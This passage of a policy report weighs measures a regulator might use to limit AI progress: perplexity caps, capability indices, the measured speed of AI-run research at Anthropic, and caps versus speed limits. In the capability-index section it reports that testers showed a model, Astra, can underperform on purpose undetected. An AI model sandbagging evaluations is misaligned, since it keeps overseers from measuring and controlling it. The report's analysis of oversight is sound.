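Pachocki never proposed to rely on loss alone, so these objections apply mainly to a loss limit used without other measures. Ivanov has estimated how much such a limit would slow progress. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he found that scores on Epoch AI's public index still rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a cap on perplexity would slow progress to about half its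 usual speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. That would be a large effect, though it would not stop progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies at the cap would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning.

### Capability indices

An index measures the finished model, so it includes what reinforcement learning added. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues. It addresses a common problem with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Each benchmark is informative only for the short time when models score well above 0% and well below 100%, because near either end, models of different ability get almost the same score.

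Scores on MMLU, a widely used exam, came close to their practical maximum within five years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A rule banning models that scored over 95% would therefore never have blocked any model.

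The index gives each model one number for capability (C) and each benchmark one number for difficulty (D) and another for how sharply scores rise (s). In the usual form of such a curve, the expected score is:

1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

With s set to 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A model five units above the difficulty scores 99.3%, and one more unit raises that only to 99.8%. The statistical method finds the values that best fit the known scores. Because different benchmarks cover different ranges of ability, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. The first version combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

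On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. Epoch AI finds that frontier scores began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. According to Ivanov, Epoch estimates the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year.

An index can saturate too, if models master all its tests before anyone adds harder ones. Its margins of error also matter more in a rule than in a ranking. The range for Gemini 3 Pro was 151.5 to 158.4, so it would have been uncertain whether the model exceeded a limit of 155. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes better-justified estimates of this uncertainty, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to compare the middle or the top of the range with the limit.

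Because an index combines many abilities into a single number, a model could stay under a general limit and still be exceptionally good at hacking. An index therefore can't replace tests for particular dangers. The full score also comes late, because developers can test unfinished versions during training but can fully score only the finished model. By then, a thief could steal the weights.

Kaplan considers an index harder to game than loss, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. This is mostly right, but testers have already shown that Astra can underperform on purpose undetected, and a company could also test a model with little time to reason and poor tools. Test set-ups differ even when no one is trying to game the index. Anthropic's chart of index scores uses the best internal settings for Claude and publicly available settings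 for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's index is also a separate version built mostly on private benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, warns that scores from this version aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Whichever score a rule used, it would have to cover unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to test such internal models directly because they are the most likely to speed up the next round of research.

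### The speed of AI-run research

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, a regulator could measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies have tried several ways to measure this. Anthropic, for example, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code.

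Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the danger, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model's risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence.

A more direct method is to look for a bend in the capability curve. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. By then a company would already have made four to six months' worth of progress at the old rate.

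METR used this approach, along with interviews and internal data, when it spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed of AI-run research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

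The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. A government inspector bound to secrecy could see the evidence without publishing it, although citizens would then have to trust the inspector.

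Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the wording of a limit can matter. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said the true figure was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 gives the company room to choose its answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

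The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, which may be just because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the late-2025 change, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A rule aimed at AI-run research would have to separate these causes, but a rule aimed at the overall pace would not.

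Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed by the assessment. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If nostalgebraist is right, that extrapolation is based on a one-time jump rather than a trend.

### Limiting the rate or the level

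In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This differs from OpenAI's limits on how capable AI becomes, even if both use the same unit. Suppose the best model scores 180 on some index, and automated research would add 60 points a year. The table compares a cap at 200 with a speed limit of 15 points a year.

| Time from now | No limit | Cap at 200 | Limit of 15 points a year |
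|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 200 | 200 | 185 |
| 1 year | 240 | 200 | 195 |
| 2 years | 300 | 200 | 210 |
| 4 years | 420 | 200 | 240 |

Under the cap, capability reaches 200 in four months and stays there while the cap holds. Under the speed limit, the world has 16 months to prepare for 200, but development continues past 200 whether or not anyone is ready. A cap makes sense if people can name a level at which their safeguards would fail. If they can't, but know that testers, lawmakers and defenders need time at every step, a speed limit is more useful.

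A speed limit also needs a better measure than a cap does. A regulator can enforce a cap by knowing only whether a model is above it, but a speed limit requires a scale on which each point means the same thing, and there is little reason to think that going from 180 to 195 matters as much as going from 130 to 145 did. The regulator would also have to decide whose speed to limit. If the limit applied to each company, it would stop companies that are behind from catching up, even though they add nothing to the frontier. If it applied only to the best model in the world, companies would race to use up the allowance.

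Amodei has suggested a simpler limit, in which a company would wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research, while evaluators test it. Suppose the first generation of models takes four months to develop and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. The times are 4, 3, 2.25 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 16 months, however many generations follow. With a one-month halt after each generation, ten generations take about 25 months instead of 15, and every generation takes at least a month, including the halt. A halt of ten days would still allow up to 36 generations a year. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

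The waiting period has the advantage of being measured in days, a unit nobody disputes. But a developer could avoid the wait by updating one model continuously and never announcing that it had finished a new one. The rule would therefore have to specify how large an update starts the waiting period, which would require one of the other measures.
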